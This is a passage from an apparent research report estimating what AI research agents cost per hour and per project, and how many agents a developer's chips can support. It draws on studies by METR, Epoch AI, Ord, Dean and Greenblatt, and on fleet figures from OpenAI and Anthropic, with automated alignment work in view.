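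Human checking can be expensive in practice. The ten-week project on neural-network design took one to two hours of human oversight a day during its active phases, plus the times when the researcher stepped in. If every weekday was active, that oversight would cost $7,500 to $15,000 at $150 an hour. The project's roughly 2,400 GPU-hours would cost about $6,000 at $2.50 each, the rate that Jaffe and Sherburn use, and its tens of millions of tokens would probably cost a few hundred dollars. The researchers do not claim that the agent was cheaper than a person. OpenAI also reports that, over six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully took at least one human intervention.

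### Prices in the studies

The April 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues cost about $22 per agent-hour, including tokens and the chips used to train the small models, in runs of up to two hours. In August, Chen and colleagues put the cost of their agents at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they pay human researchers. The $4 covers only API inference, so the difference from $22 doesn't mean that the price fell by four-fifths in four months.

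By a rough estimate, the missing chip time for training would add perhaps a dollar to the $4. Each method in the August study trained for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip, and five agents running for the full 48 hours (240 agent-hours) produced roughly 150 scored methods for each failure. Training therefore took about 75 chip-hours per failure, or around 20 minutes per agent-hour. Scoring the methods would add more to the cost.

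The $4 is also the price of an hour, not of a result. Those 240 agent-hours cost about $960, or a little over $6 for each scored method, but the purpose was to find one good method. Finding it cost the full $960 plus the chips. The $960 would pay for a little over six hours of a researcher's time, so the search was still cheap, though not 37 times cheaper than a person, as the two hourly rates might suggest.

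Agents working on open-ended questions can cost much more per hour. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent in the Princeton-led study spent about $60 of API credit per hour of clock time.

Jaffe and Sherburn made the cleanest comparison of whole projects. They wrote eight new research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model, and recruited 24 experts to attempt them. Each expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 chip for at most 40 hours. AI models then attempted the same problems with the same coding agent and limits. The baseline was the best expert attempt on each problem.

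Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much chip time as the best experts to reach a given score, although the uncertainty range extends from barely more efficient than the experts to more than four times as efficient. Its runs cost $282 on average, including all the agents' tokens and the chips. The experts' runs cost $9,123 on average, mostly salary at $119 an hour.

This comparison is fairer than one between hourly rates, because both sides had to produce the same kind of result. It still favors the agents, since the researchers designed the problems to be easy to score. In a variant of four of the problems, the researchers withheld the scoring method and the validation data that a model could use to check its progress. An earlier model, Opus 5.0, was about half as efficient on this variant, though with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. Much alignment research has no ready-made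 score, and $282 probably underestimates its cost.

### What OpenAI's researchers spend

OpenAI's usage figures indicate how much inference researchers use when they have plenty of it. The company reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The software developer Simon Willison reads OpenAI's chart as showing a median near zero in February, about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. At $150 an hour, a researcher's eight-hour day costs $1,200. The median researcher's inference therefore costs about half as much as the researcher's time, and inference for the researcher at the 90th percentile costs almost six times as much.

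An agent-hour probably costs the median researcher at OpenAI more than $24. OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, an average of 24.8 agent-hours per person. Dividing the median spend of $600 by that average gives about $24, close to Anthropic's $22. But a few heavy users raise the average hours without moving the median spend, so the median researcher probably runs far fewer than 24.8 agent-hours. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, users at the company's 99th percentile regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours a day.

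The published figures set a minimum for average spending. If a tenth of the researchers spend at least $7,000 a day, they add at least $700 to the daily average. The next 40 percent spend at least $600 each, which adds at least $240. Average spending is therefore at least $940 a day, and the average price is at least $38 per agent-hour. The true figure could be several times higher, because the calculation assumes that everyone spends the lowest amount consistent with the published figures.

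Even the $38 figure is approximate. OpenAI counts every member of its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and its figures cover most but not all of the tools they use. The amounts are API prices, so they don't show what the tokens cost OpenAI to produce.

| Source | Figure | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, April 2026 | About $22 per agent-hour | Tokens and chips for training |
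| Chen and colleagues, August 2026 | About $4 per agent-hour | Tokens only |
| Jaffe and Sherburn, Opus 5.5 | $282 per project | Tokens and chips |
| Jaffe and Sherburn, human experts | $9,123 per project | Salary, chips and the coding agent's tokens |
| OpenAI, median researcher | Over $600 per day | Tokens only, at API prices |
| OpenAI, 90th percentile | Over $7,000 per day | Tokens only, at API prices |

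### Whether the hourly cost is rising

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that the hourly price of AI work is rising at the edge of what models can do. He calculates the price per human-equivalent hour by dividing the cost of running a model on a task as long as its time horizon by the number of hours the task would take a person. If he is right, falling prices may not solve a shortage of inference compute.

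His evidence is a METR chart of how long a task people and models can complete for a given amount of money. For people, the relationship is close to proportional, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. For models, task length grows quickly with spending at first and then flattens, until spending more on tokens achieves almost nothing.

Ord marks two points on each model's curve. The "sweet spot" is where the model costs least per hour. The "saturation point" is where lengthening the horizon by 1 percent takes 10 percent more spending. He admits the second definition is somewhat arbitrary. The sweet spots range from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, while the human engineers cost $120 an hour.

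Costs are much higher near the limit of each model's ability. Grok 4's cost rises from $0.40 to $13 an hour. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 costs $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, or $525 an attempt. It fails half the time at that length, so a success costs $1,050 before the cost of checking it, compared with $180 for a person to do the task.

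Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are growing exponentially. If so, part of the growth in time horizons comes from higher spending, and agents will be able to do a task some time before it makes economic sense to use them for it. Ord acknowledges that his data are limited. The chart covers few models, he did not fit a trend against release dates, and METR's costs for the OpenAI models may be several times too high.

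Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reportedly reanalyzed METR's data and found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost has not risen. This conflicts with Ord's claim, because his hourly cost divides by human hours and is therefore the same ratio multiplied by a wage. An agent's total bill can grow as fast as task length without making the agent less competitive, since a person's bill grows too. It becomes less competitive only if its bill grows faster than the person's. Ord's handful of curves suggest that this is happening, but they are weak evidence against Redwood's fuller analysis.

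*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, makes a different objection. It accepts that new abilities can be expensive when they first appear, but points out that Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they came out, so his data can't show how quickly an ability gets cheaper afterward. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. Costs fall because smaller models learn to match older, larger ones, models use fewer tokens to reach an answer, and chips improve.

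One of its examples is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of them. In December, a newer model needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of around fivefold a year.

Epoch AI also cautions that very small models may never be good general agents, and that models that learn by imitating larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use. In September 2026, it raised its estimate of the fall in price to a factor of 13 per year, which means the price halves about every three months.

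Both sides can be right, because Epoch AI tracks the price of a fixed level of ability, while Ord tracks the price of the newest ability. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found both patterns. The price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, but much of the progress on difficult benchmarks came only from using more expensive models. Once an ability is no longer new, its price can fall a great deal. On a set of machine-learning coding tasks, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* reports that GPT-4's June 2023 score cost about $0.60 per task at the time, and that a later open model reached the same score for about $0.0014.

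Zhu's price index gives a more cautious estimate. He combined more than 21,000 list prices with an estimate of each model's ability from its benchmark scores, then used hedonic regression to separate the effect of ability on price from the effect of time. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given level of ability fell about 40 percent a year, with a plausible range of 10 to 59 percent. Existing models barely got cheaper, and the drop came almost entirely from better new models sold at similar prices. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

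That 40 percent is far from Epoch AI's factor of 13, but the two figures measure different things. Zhu's covers the whole market and counts tokens, so it misses savings from models that need fewer tokens. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach each level of performance.

For research, the price per completed task would be more useful than either, and Zhu tried to measure it. The August 2026 version of his paper included a result, but the November revision withdraws it because every range he calculated included both a rise and a fall. He had measured how many tokens each model uses per task only once, in July or August 2026, and had applied that measurement to all the earlier months. His data cover 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, too few to test that estimate.

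How much these trends help alignment research depends on the problem. Reducing a well-known failure in a small model takes roughly the same ability each year, so its cost should fall along Epoch AI's curve. Helping to align a new model more capable than any before it may take agents close to the limit of what is possible, where Ord's prices apply. A developer could wait a year for those prices to fall, but by then it will probably have a more capable model to align.

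### The budget at which people become cheaper

An agent can be cheaper than a person for the first part of a project and more expensive for the rest. METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. Below that budget the agent achieves more, and above it the person does. The measure counts all costs in dollars, including tokens, experiments and wages.

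METR used the NanoGPT speedrun as a test case. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 successive improvements.

To estimate what human progress costs, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors. They remembered spending about 24 hours on each of six improvements, which together gave a 9.8 percent speedup. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every improvement from the code and the discussions around it, then raised those estimates to match the interviews. The final estimate was 16 hours for each 1 percent of speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. This omits the contributors' spending on chips, which was small, and about 500 hours that one of them had spent over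 the year thinking and talking about ideas.

METR then gave agents running on six models up to $10,000 each, five days and 32 H100 chips. They started from a speedrun record set in March 2026. Agents using GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no progress, since their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 percent (an expenditure horizon of $3,300) and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent ($2,300). People had put an estimated $250,000 of work into the speedrun by then, so an agent could replace one or two human contributions but not the whole project.

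The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost, as METR's own check makes clear.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes the result for Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120. The individual numbers are less trustworthy than the general pattern, which is that agents made most of their gains early and further money bought less and less.

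METR compares the work of AI agents to apple picking. An agent picks the low apples cheaply but can't reach the higher ones, so once the low apples are gone, a second agent of the same kind has nothing left to pick. People pick more slowly but can reach higher. This is a problem for any plan that relies on running more copies of an agent, because the ten-thousandth agent-hour costs as much as the first and may achieve far less.

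Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs and running the agents made up the rest, so free inference would have saved only 10 to 30 percent. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, because the agents always had 32 chips available and used them freely. But the split was similar in *RSI Arena* (2026), where ten agents competed to train a language model. GPT-6 Astra used $288 of API credit, nearly all it had. Each agent could also use 1,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $2,500 at $2.50 an hour.

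The quality of the agents' work was mixed too. The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70 percent of the ideas from the two best agents were good enough to adopt. Those ideas accounted for 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. He called most of the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the rest were tricks that worked only for this contest's exact target.

A sensible lab would switch from the agent to people well before the expenditure horizon, the point where total progress is equal, because by then each extra dollar has been achieving less with the agent than it would with a person. The best time to switch is as soon as the next dollar would achieve more with a person. METR calls the money saved by that point the cost saving. It can be much smaller than the horizon, but the two are similar when the agent's returns fall off steeply. METR tested only agents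 working alone. A researcher who uses agents well should do better than either a person or an agent alone, although METR's earlier work found that people sometimes do worse with AI help than without it.

Newer models may already have changed the result. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR had not tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment included Opus 5.5, which on average outperformed the best experts at about a thirtieth of the cost. If an agent stays ahead at every level of spending, the two curves never cross and there is no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this became true across all frontier AI research, it would count as automated AI research by many definitions.

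The problems themselves probably explain part of the difference between the two tests. In the speedrun, people had been removing inefficiencies for almost two years before METR's agents started, and other agents had already contributed. Jaffe and Sherburn's problems were new, so most of the easy improvements were still available. Each new AI model that shows a familiar failure is also a fairly new problem. Agents may therefore stay cheap for fixing known failures even if they remain poor value for improving something that experts have already worked on for years.

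## How many AI researchers a company's chips can run

Money can buy agent-hours only if there are chips to run the agents. The number of agents a developer can run at once depends on how much computing power it has and how much each agent uses. Estimates for a single leading company range from about 20,000 to 300 million human-equivalent workers. Outsiders know the number of chips fairly well, so most of this spread comes from disagreement about how much computing power one worker needs. The largest fleet that a company has reported is about 30,000 agents.

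### From chips to tokens

The usual estimate takes two steps:

tokens per day = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × 86,400 ÷ operations per token

workers = tokens per day ÷ tokens in one person's workday

In October 2025 Epoch AI did this calculation for OpenAI. Because companies own several kinds of chip, it counted them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. From press reports, it estimated that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 44 percent of them, or 480,000, to run models and the rest for training and experiments.

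An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that is good enough for inference. At full speed, 480,000 of them would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations a day. Chips run far below full speed when they serve users, partly because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumed that they reach 5 to 30 percent of full speed, and its estimate of 10²⁵ usable operations a day is about an eighth of the maximum.

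The next input is the number of operations per token. A model performs roughly two operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter it uses for that token. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-5, but Epoch AI guessed that it has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, which implies 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Dividing 10²⁵ operations a day by those figures gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

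Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's daily token total from traffic. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each makes 16 trillion. Adding a quarter for API use by outside developers brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two methods to get a median estimate of 19 trillion. Google reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, a little over 30 trillion a day, so the estimate for OpenAI is at least plausible.

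The traffic method also counts mostly tokens that were already going to ChatGPT users, so OpenAI could have used the chips that produced them for research only by serving fewer customers.

### Tokens in a workday

Converting a token count into a number of workers requires a guess about how many tokens equal a day of human work, and the result depends more on this guess than on anything else in the calculation.

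Epoch AI's first conversion used thinking speed. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. On some tasks it is worth more. For example, Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text using far fewer tokens than a person would think through. On harder tasks, a model may write pages of reasoning to reach a conclusion an expert sees at once.

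The second conversion used the software tasks from which METR measures time horizons. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour workday of these tasks therefore takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's daily output would match the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

Instead of counting tokens, some earlier researchers divided a company's computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 10²⁵ operations a day can run only about 100,000 brains. Nobody knows the brain's computing power with any confidence, and the method assumes that a model needs as much computing as a brain to do the same job. The calculation also assumes that each brain runs all day, so counting only an eight-hour workday would triple the result.

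Epoch AI combined the first two conversions and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. This roughly 750-fold range is wider than the range of the conversions because the number of tokens is also uncertain.

| Basis for one workday | Computing per workday | Workers on all of OpenAI's inference chips | Workers on 1% of all its chips |
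|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 80 million | 1.8 million |
| METR's tasks, low token use | 800,000 tokens | 24 million | 550,000 |
| Epoch AI's median | about 2.7 million tokens | 7 million | 160,000 |
| METR's tasks, high token use | 8 million tokens | 2.4 million | 55,000 |
| Brain's computing power | about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations | 100,000 | 2,300 |

METR's tasks are probably the best basis for an estimate about alignment research, because they at least involve writing and running code. But Epoch AI's figure covers only tasks that AI can already do. Seven million workers who can debug a training script can't help with a question that none of them can answer, and the Princeton-led study found many such questions.

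### One percent of the chips

A developer would not give all its inference chips to alignment research, so a small share is a more useful case. One percent of OpenAI's 1.1 million chips is 11,000. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 480,000 chips can run 7 million workers, or about 15 per chip, so 11,000 chips could run about 160,000. The ends of the interval give about 9,000 and about 7 million workers.

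Those numbers are large compared with the human workforce. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 10,000 people in total, many of whom aren't researchers. Even the bottom of the interval would nearly match that total, using one percent of one company's chips.

OpenAI has more chips now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has estimates for five developers at the end of 2025. The last column below is a new calculation that applies the October 2025 ratio of 15 workers per chip.

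| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Workers on 1% of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 250,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 230,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 170,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 150,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 90,000 |

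OpenAI's number is the most reliable of these, because the company has disclosed that its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes how to convert that power into a number of chips, using the specifications of the chip models OpenAI probably rents. The resulting estimate also fits the company's spending. OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025, which would rent about 900,000 H100-equivalents for a year at $2 an hour each. That is about the average size of a fleet that grew at a constant percentage rate from 386,000 to 1.74 million over the year.

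None of this narrows the estimate of the number of workers much. The interval for the number of chips OpenAI has runs from about 30 percent below the median to 25 percent above it, while the number of workers per chip could be off by a factor of 40 in the upward direction alone.

In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between serving customers and research and development, so each half had roughly 870,000 chips by December. If agents ran on the research half, using 1 percent of the whole fleet would take up 2 percent of that half. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development computing went to research and experiments, and much less to the final training runs that produce new models. Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers. A research lead who wants more agents would therefore mostly take chips from other people's experiments.

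Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity each to grow about fourfold by the end of 2026. OpenAI would then have around 7 million H100-equivalents, and one percent of them would run about a million workers at the same ratio. The ratio may not hold, because newer models can use more operations per token and more tokens per task.

### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

With the same chips, a developer can run many slow copies of an AI researcher or a few fast ones, and the choice changes the total amount of work they do. A count of copies is therefore incomplete without their speed.

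*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of how AI might develop, gives the clearest account of this choice. In the scenario, the leading company has about 15 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and uses 6 percent of them to run AI researchers. Dean summarizes the result as about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, but the detailed table lists 600,000 copies, each producing 430 tokens a second. Epoch AI puts human thinking at about 8 tokens a second, so 430 is about 50 times as fast.

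Dean calculates in memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, because this usually limits how fast a model can write. To produce one token, the chip must read the model's parameters and the cache, a stored record of the conversation so far. The chip reads the parameters once for all the copies in a batch, but it must read a separate cache for each copy.

His example uses 1,000 specialized chips of a kind he expects in 2027, each with 200 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. The model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes. If each chip holds 440 copies, it reads 5 terabytes of parameters and 11 terabytes of caches in each step, which advances every copy by one token. For speed, the developer can instead spread the model over ten chips and run only ten copies on them. Together, the ten chips read about 5.3 terabytes per step, nearly all of it parameters,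 and finish each step much sooner.

| | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Speed relative to human thinking | about 5 times | about 160 times |
| Total tokens per second | 20 million | 1.35 million |

Each copy runs 30 times as fast, but the developer has only 1/440 as many copies, so total output falls to about a fifteenth. Sharing one reading of the parameters among ten copies takes much more chip time per unit of output than sharing it among 440.

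Dean assumes that each copy's record averages 20,000 tokens, but research agents often have records of hundreds of thousands. If the cache grows in proportion, a copy with a 200,000-token record takes ten times the memory, so each chip can hold 44 copies instead of 440. The copies would run no faster, so total output would fall by 90%. Engineers have ways to shrink the cache, but long-running agents are likely to be much more expensive to host than chatbots.

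Fast copies are worth running when each step of the work depends on the one before. A long proof or a difficult bug may take one copy a day at the slow setting and under an hour at the fast one, and adding more slow copies wouldn't help much. Slow copies are better when the work splits into separate attempts, as in the April 2026 experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, where nine agents followed nine different leads. Neither setting helps an agent that is waiting for a training run to finish. Dean guesses that a company would value number and speed about equally in 2027 and lean toward speed in 2028, as extra copies add less and less.

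The forecast for chips has held up so far. Dean projected that the leading company would use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, close to the 900,000 implied by Epoch AI's later figures for OpenAI. The rest is much less certain. Dean calls his breakdown of how a company would use its chips "a best guess not an informed forecast". He also assumes that the best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while improving from the level of a median human researcher to far beyond any person's. If the model stayed at 10 trillion, the same chips would run only about a fifth as many copies at the same speed. Most of that shrinkage depends on the AI researchers making rapid progress, so the number of copies a company can run depends partly on how well those copies do their research.

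### Few copies of the first capable models

Before 2025, forecasters often estimated future AI workforces from training runs. The chips that trained a model can run it afterward, and training takes roughly three times as many operations per token as running does. Suppose a company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days. At the same efficiency, its chips could then process 900 billion tokens a day, enough for nearly 4 million workers at human thinking speed. For the much larger training runs of the future, this method gives tens or hundreds of millions of human equivalents as soon as a model can match the top human experts. Another line of reasoning leads to a much smaller number at the time that matters most.

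Ryan Greenblatt disputes this in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. He wrote it after OpenAI's o3 model showed that a model can do better on hard problems by using far more computing on each one. If a developer can improve ability this way, the first AI system to match top experts may need a great deal of computing for each task. The developer would then reach expert-level performance earlier than it otherwise could, but could run very few copies of the system.

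His rough calculation starts from OpenAI's spending on computing, which was about $5 billion that year, or $570,000 an hour. Spending was growing about threefold a year, so after three years a company might spend $15 million an hour. He then supposes that expert-level AI costs ten times as much as a human expert paid $300 an hour, or $3,000 per hour of expert work. At that price, the company could buy 5,000 hours of expert work every hour. People work only about a quarter of the hours in a week, so 5,000 AI experts working around the clock would match the output of about 20,000 people.

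The spending forecast has been accurate so far. Tripling each year for two years gives $45 billion, and OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Redoing the rest of the calculation with $50 billion gives about 7,600 human equivalents if the company uses all its chips. With one percent of its computing, it could run 76 expert-level researchers, about as many as a medium-sized university department employs.

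The result depends heavily on the assumed cost, which nobody knows. If the first expert-level system cost as much as a person, the estimate would rise from 7,600 to 76,000, and at a hundredth of a person's cost it would be 7.6 million. In Toby Ord's figures, models cost far more per hour near the limit of their ability than on easier tasks, which gives some support to a high starting cost. In Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison, Opus 5.5 beat the best experts at about a thirtieth of the cost, which suggests a lower one, but only for research problems with a ready-made score.

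Greenblatt doesn't expect the scarcity to last. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, was about as capable as GPT-4 at roughly a hundredth of the price. It came about a year and a half after GPT-4 was trained, so efficiency improved about twentyfold a year. He admits that he picked a striking example, but he expects AI systems to speed up this progress. If efficiency improved fiftyfold in a year, chips that could run 20,000 human equivalents could then run a million. In the discussion under his post, he says the scarcity might last three months or less.

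Three months could still matter a great deal for safety. A developer that has just reached expert-level AI would have a few thousand expert-level researchers, and every team in the company would want them. A reader of the post asked why this would matter if costs will fall so quickly. Greenblatt answered that falling costs also make stronger systems affordable. By the time expert-level labor is plentiful, the developer can also run a small number of clearly superhuman copies for what expert-level copies cost at first. Alignment researchers would most need to understand these superhuman systems, which would arrive at the same time as the cheap labor.

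He also notes that a developer might not use the expert-level copies at all. If less able copies can do most tasks at a hundredth of the price, the developer may get more research from many of them than from a few expert-level ones.

### The fleets that companies run

Companies have begun to publish how many agents they run for their own research. Anthropic has said that in August 2026 "approximately 30,000 agents" were doing research and engineering there at any one time, as quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research.

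OpenAI reports running time instead. In mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, up sharply from before June, when they ran for less time in total than its researchers worked. Pistillo and colleagues quote a figure of 5.7 by November. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives this as 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, eleven times the level in May. If that is right, the August and November figures aren't directly comparable. People work about five days in seven, so 5.7 per calendar day would be about 8 per working day, and the increase since August would be larger than the rise from 3.1 to 5.7.

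An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 5.7 a day per researcher is equivalent to about two agents running around the clock. A minority of heavy users run most of these agents. An article on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth at least 16.

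OpenAI measured only how long its agents ran, which is easy to misread as research output. Kahn (2026) made this mistake in the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, writing that the agents produce more than three days of research output for each day a human researcher works.

Neither company has published a figure that allows a direct comparison of their agent fleets. If OpenAI's research organization had 3,000 people (an invented number) and each person ran two agents, about 6,000 would be running at any moment, a fifth of Anthropic's 30,000. But Anthropic's count covers engineering as well as research, and it may include idle agents. Pistillo and colleagues also quote Anthropic as saying that its Claude sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for a person to respond. If that applies to the 30,000, about 6,000 would be active at any moment,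 and the two companies could be running about the same number.

OpenAI has also run a single project on this scale. About 10,000 coordinated agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, and generated 130 billion tokens, or about 3.5 million per agent per day. That is close to the 2.7 million tokens a day of Epoch AI's median worker, so comparing agents in a real fleet with workers in the theoretical count is reasonable.

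### Why the fleets are far smaller than the counts

At Epoch AI's median of 15 workers per chip, 30,000 agents need about 2,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.2 percent of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Taken literally, this estimate would mean that Anthropic could run ten times as many agents on about 2 percent of its chips.

Running 30,000 agents for a year takes about 263 million agent-hours. That would cost about $1 billion at the $4 an hour in the August 2026 study, or about $5.8 billion at the $22 an hour in the April study. Anthropic's computing bill was reportedly about $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $24 billion a year at that rate, so the agents would take between 4 and 24 percent of it.

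The true share is probably toward the lower end or below it. API prices normally include a profit, the $22 also covers training small models, and any idle agents among the 30,000 use almost no computing. Still, profit margins alone cannot explain the difference between 0.2 percent and 4 percent.

Part of the difference arises because Epoch AI estimated only the tokens that models generate, while an agent also rereads its whole record at every step. Generated tokens made up only about a fifth of the bill in the cost breakdown of Opus 5.5. The newest models may also be larger than GPT-5. At $2.50 an hour per H100, the $4 cost of an agent-hour would cover 1.6 H100s, while Epoch AI's median estimate is that one H100 supports 15 workers. Even if only a quarter of the $4 went on chips, each agent would need about 0.4 of an H100, so an H100 would support two or three agents. The theoretical counts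 are therefore probably at least five times too high for today's research agents.

The counts also include all of a company's inference capacity, though most of it is used to serve customers. In 2026 customer demand was growing so fast that the price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 percent.

The number of chips isn't the only limit on how many agents a company runs. OpenAI's agents ran for eleven times as many hours in October as in May. Its stock of chips was probably growing about fourfold a year, which is less than twofold in five months. Most of the growth in agents must therefore have come from using a larger share of the chips or fewer chips per agent. The number of agents couldn't have grown so quickly if chips had been the limit in May. The agents' abilities and the habits of the people using them were more likely the limit. Over roughly the same period, the share of two-to-four-hour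 tasks that OpenAI's agents finished without help doubled.

Staff time also limits how many agents a company can run, since someone has to give each agent a task and look at the result. The supply of useful tasks is another limit. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would have given up 30 percent of the team's computing to keep coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median answer was 40 percent of the team's headcount. Researchers put a high value on having agents at all, but the survey doesn't show how much another thousand would be worth.

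Computing may become the limit sooner than the theoretical counts suggest. If Anthropic's fleet grew as fast over five months as OpenAI's did, it would reach about 330,000 agents. At $4 an hour they would cost about $11.6 billion a year, nearly half of Anthropic's computing bill in mid-2026, and at $22 about $64 billion, well over twice the bill. Falling prices and new chips would offset some of this cost. But OpenAI's spending is rising faster than its agents' running time. Between August and October, the median researcher's daily use rose about fourfold at API prices, from just over $600 to $2,400, while average running time rose 1.8- to 2.6-fold. The median and the average can move differently, so this comparison is only suggestive, but each agent-hour may be becoming more expensive as researchers give agents harder work and run them on larger models.

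## Chips for running researchers and chips for running experiments

A research agent needs chips to run on, and more chips for the training runs and tests it orders. The counts of AI workers in the previous section cover only the chips that run the agents. Skeptics of automated research object that experiments need most of the chips, because every idea eventually needs a test that takes a lot of compute. If they are right, a developer with plenty of agents will have most of them waiting for chips to run their experiments.

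The objection has some historical support. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) studied 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021 and estimated that deep learning research is about five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering, where capital means mostly computers. The estimate predates research agents, so it reflects how much computing human researchers used.

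### One pool of chips

Suppose each hour of an agent's research takes *i* chip-hours of inference to run the agent and *e* chip-hours of experiments. A developer with *K* chip-hours can then afford

research-hours = K ÷ (i + e)

With 1,000 chip-hours, and with *i* and *e* both equal to 1, the developer gets 500 research-hours. If engineers halve *i* by reducing the compute needed to run the agent, it gets 667, a third more. If *e* is instead 99 and *i* is still 1, the developer gets only 10 research-hours, and halving *i* raises that to 10.05, a gain of half a percent.

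In both cases, 10 percent more chips would produce 10 percent more research, so the objection about experiments is consistent with compute still being the limit. The objection does show that agents that need less compute to run may do little to relieve that limit, and that the number of agents a company could run may be far higher than the number it could keep busy.

### Where alignment projects fall

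Alignment projects differ widely in how many chips their experiments need. In the main runs of Chen and colleagues' August 2026 study, training used roughly 0.3 chip-hours per agent-hour, in half-hour runs on one H200 chip. By the estimate in the previous section, inference took up to 1.6 chip-hours per agent-hour, so the agents probably used more computing than their training runs did.

The same study included two much larger runs, in which agents tried to reduce ten alignment failures at once. The agents worked on a 32-billion-parameter model in one run and a 72-billion-parameter model in the other. Each run had twelve agents working for seven days, each with its own eight H100s. That comes to 16,128 chip-hours and 2,016 agent-hours per run, or eight chip-hours of experiments per agent-hour.

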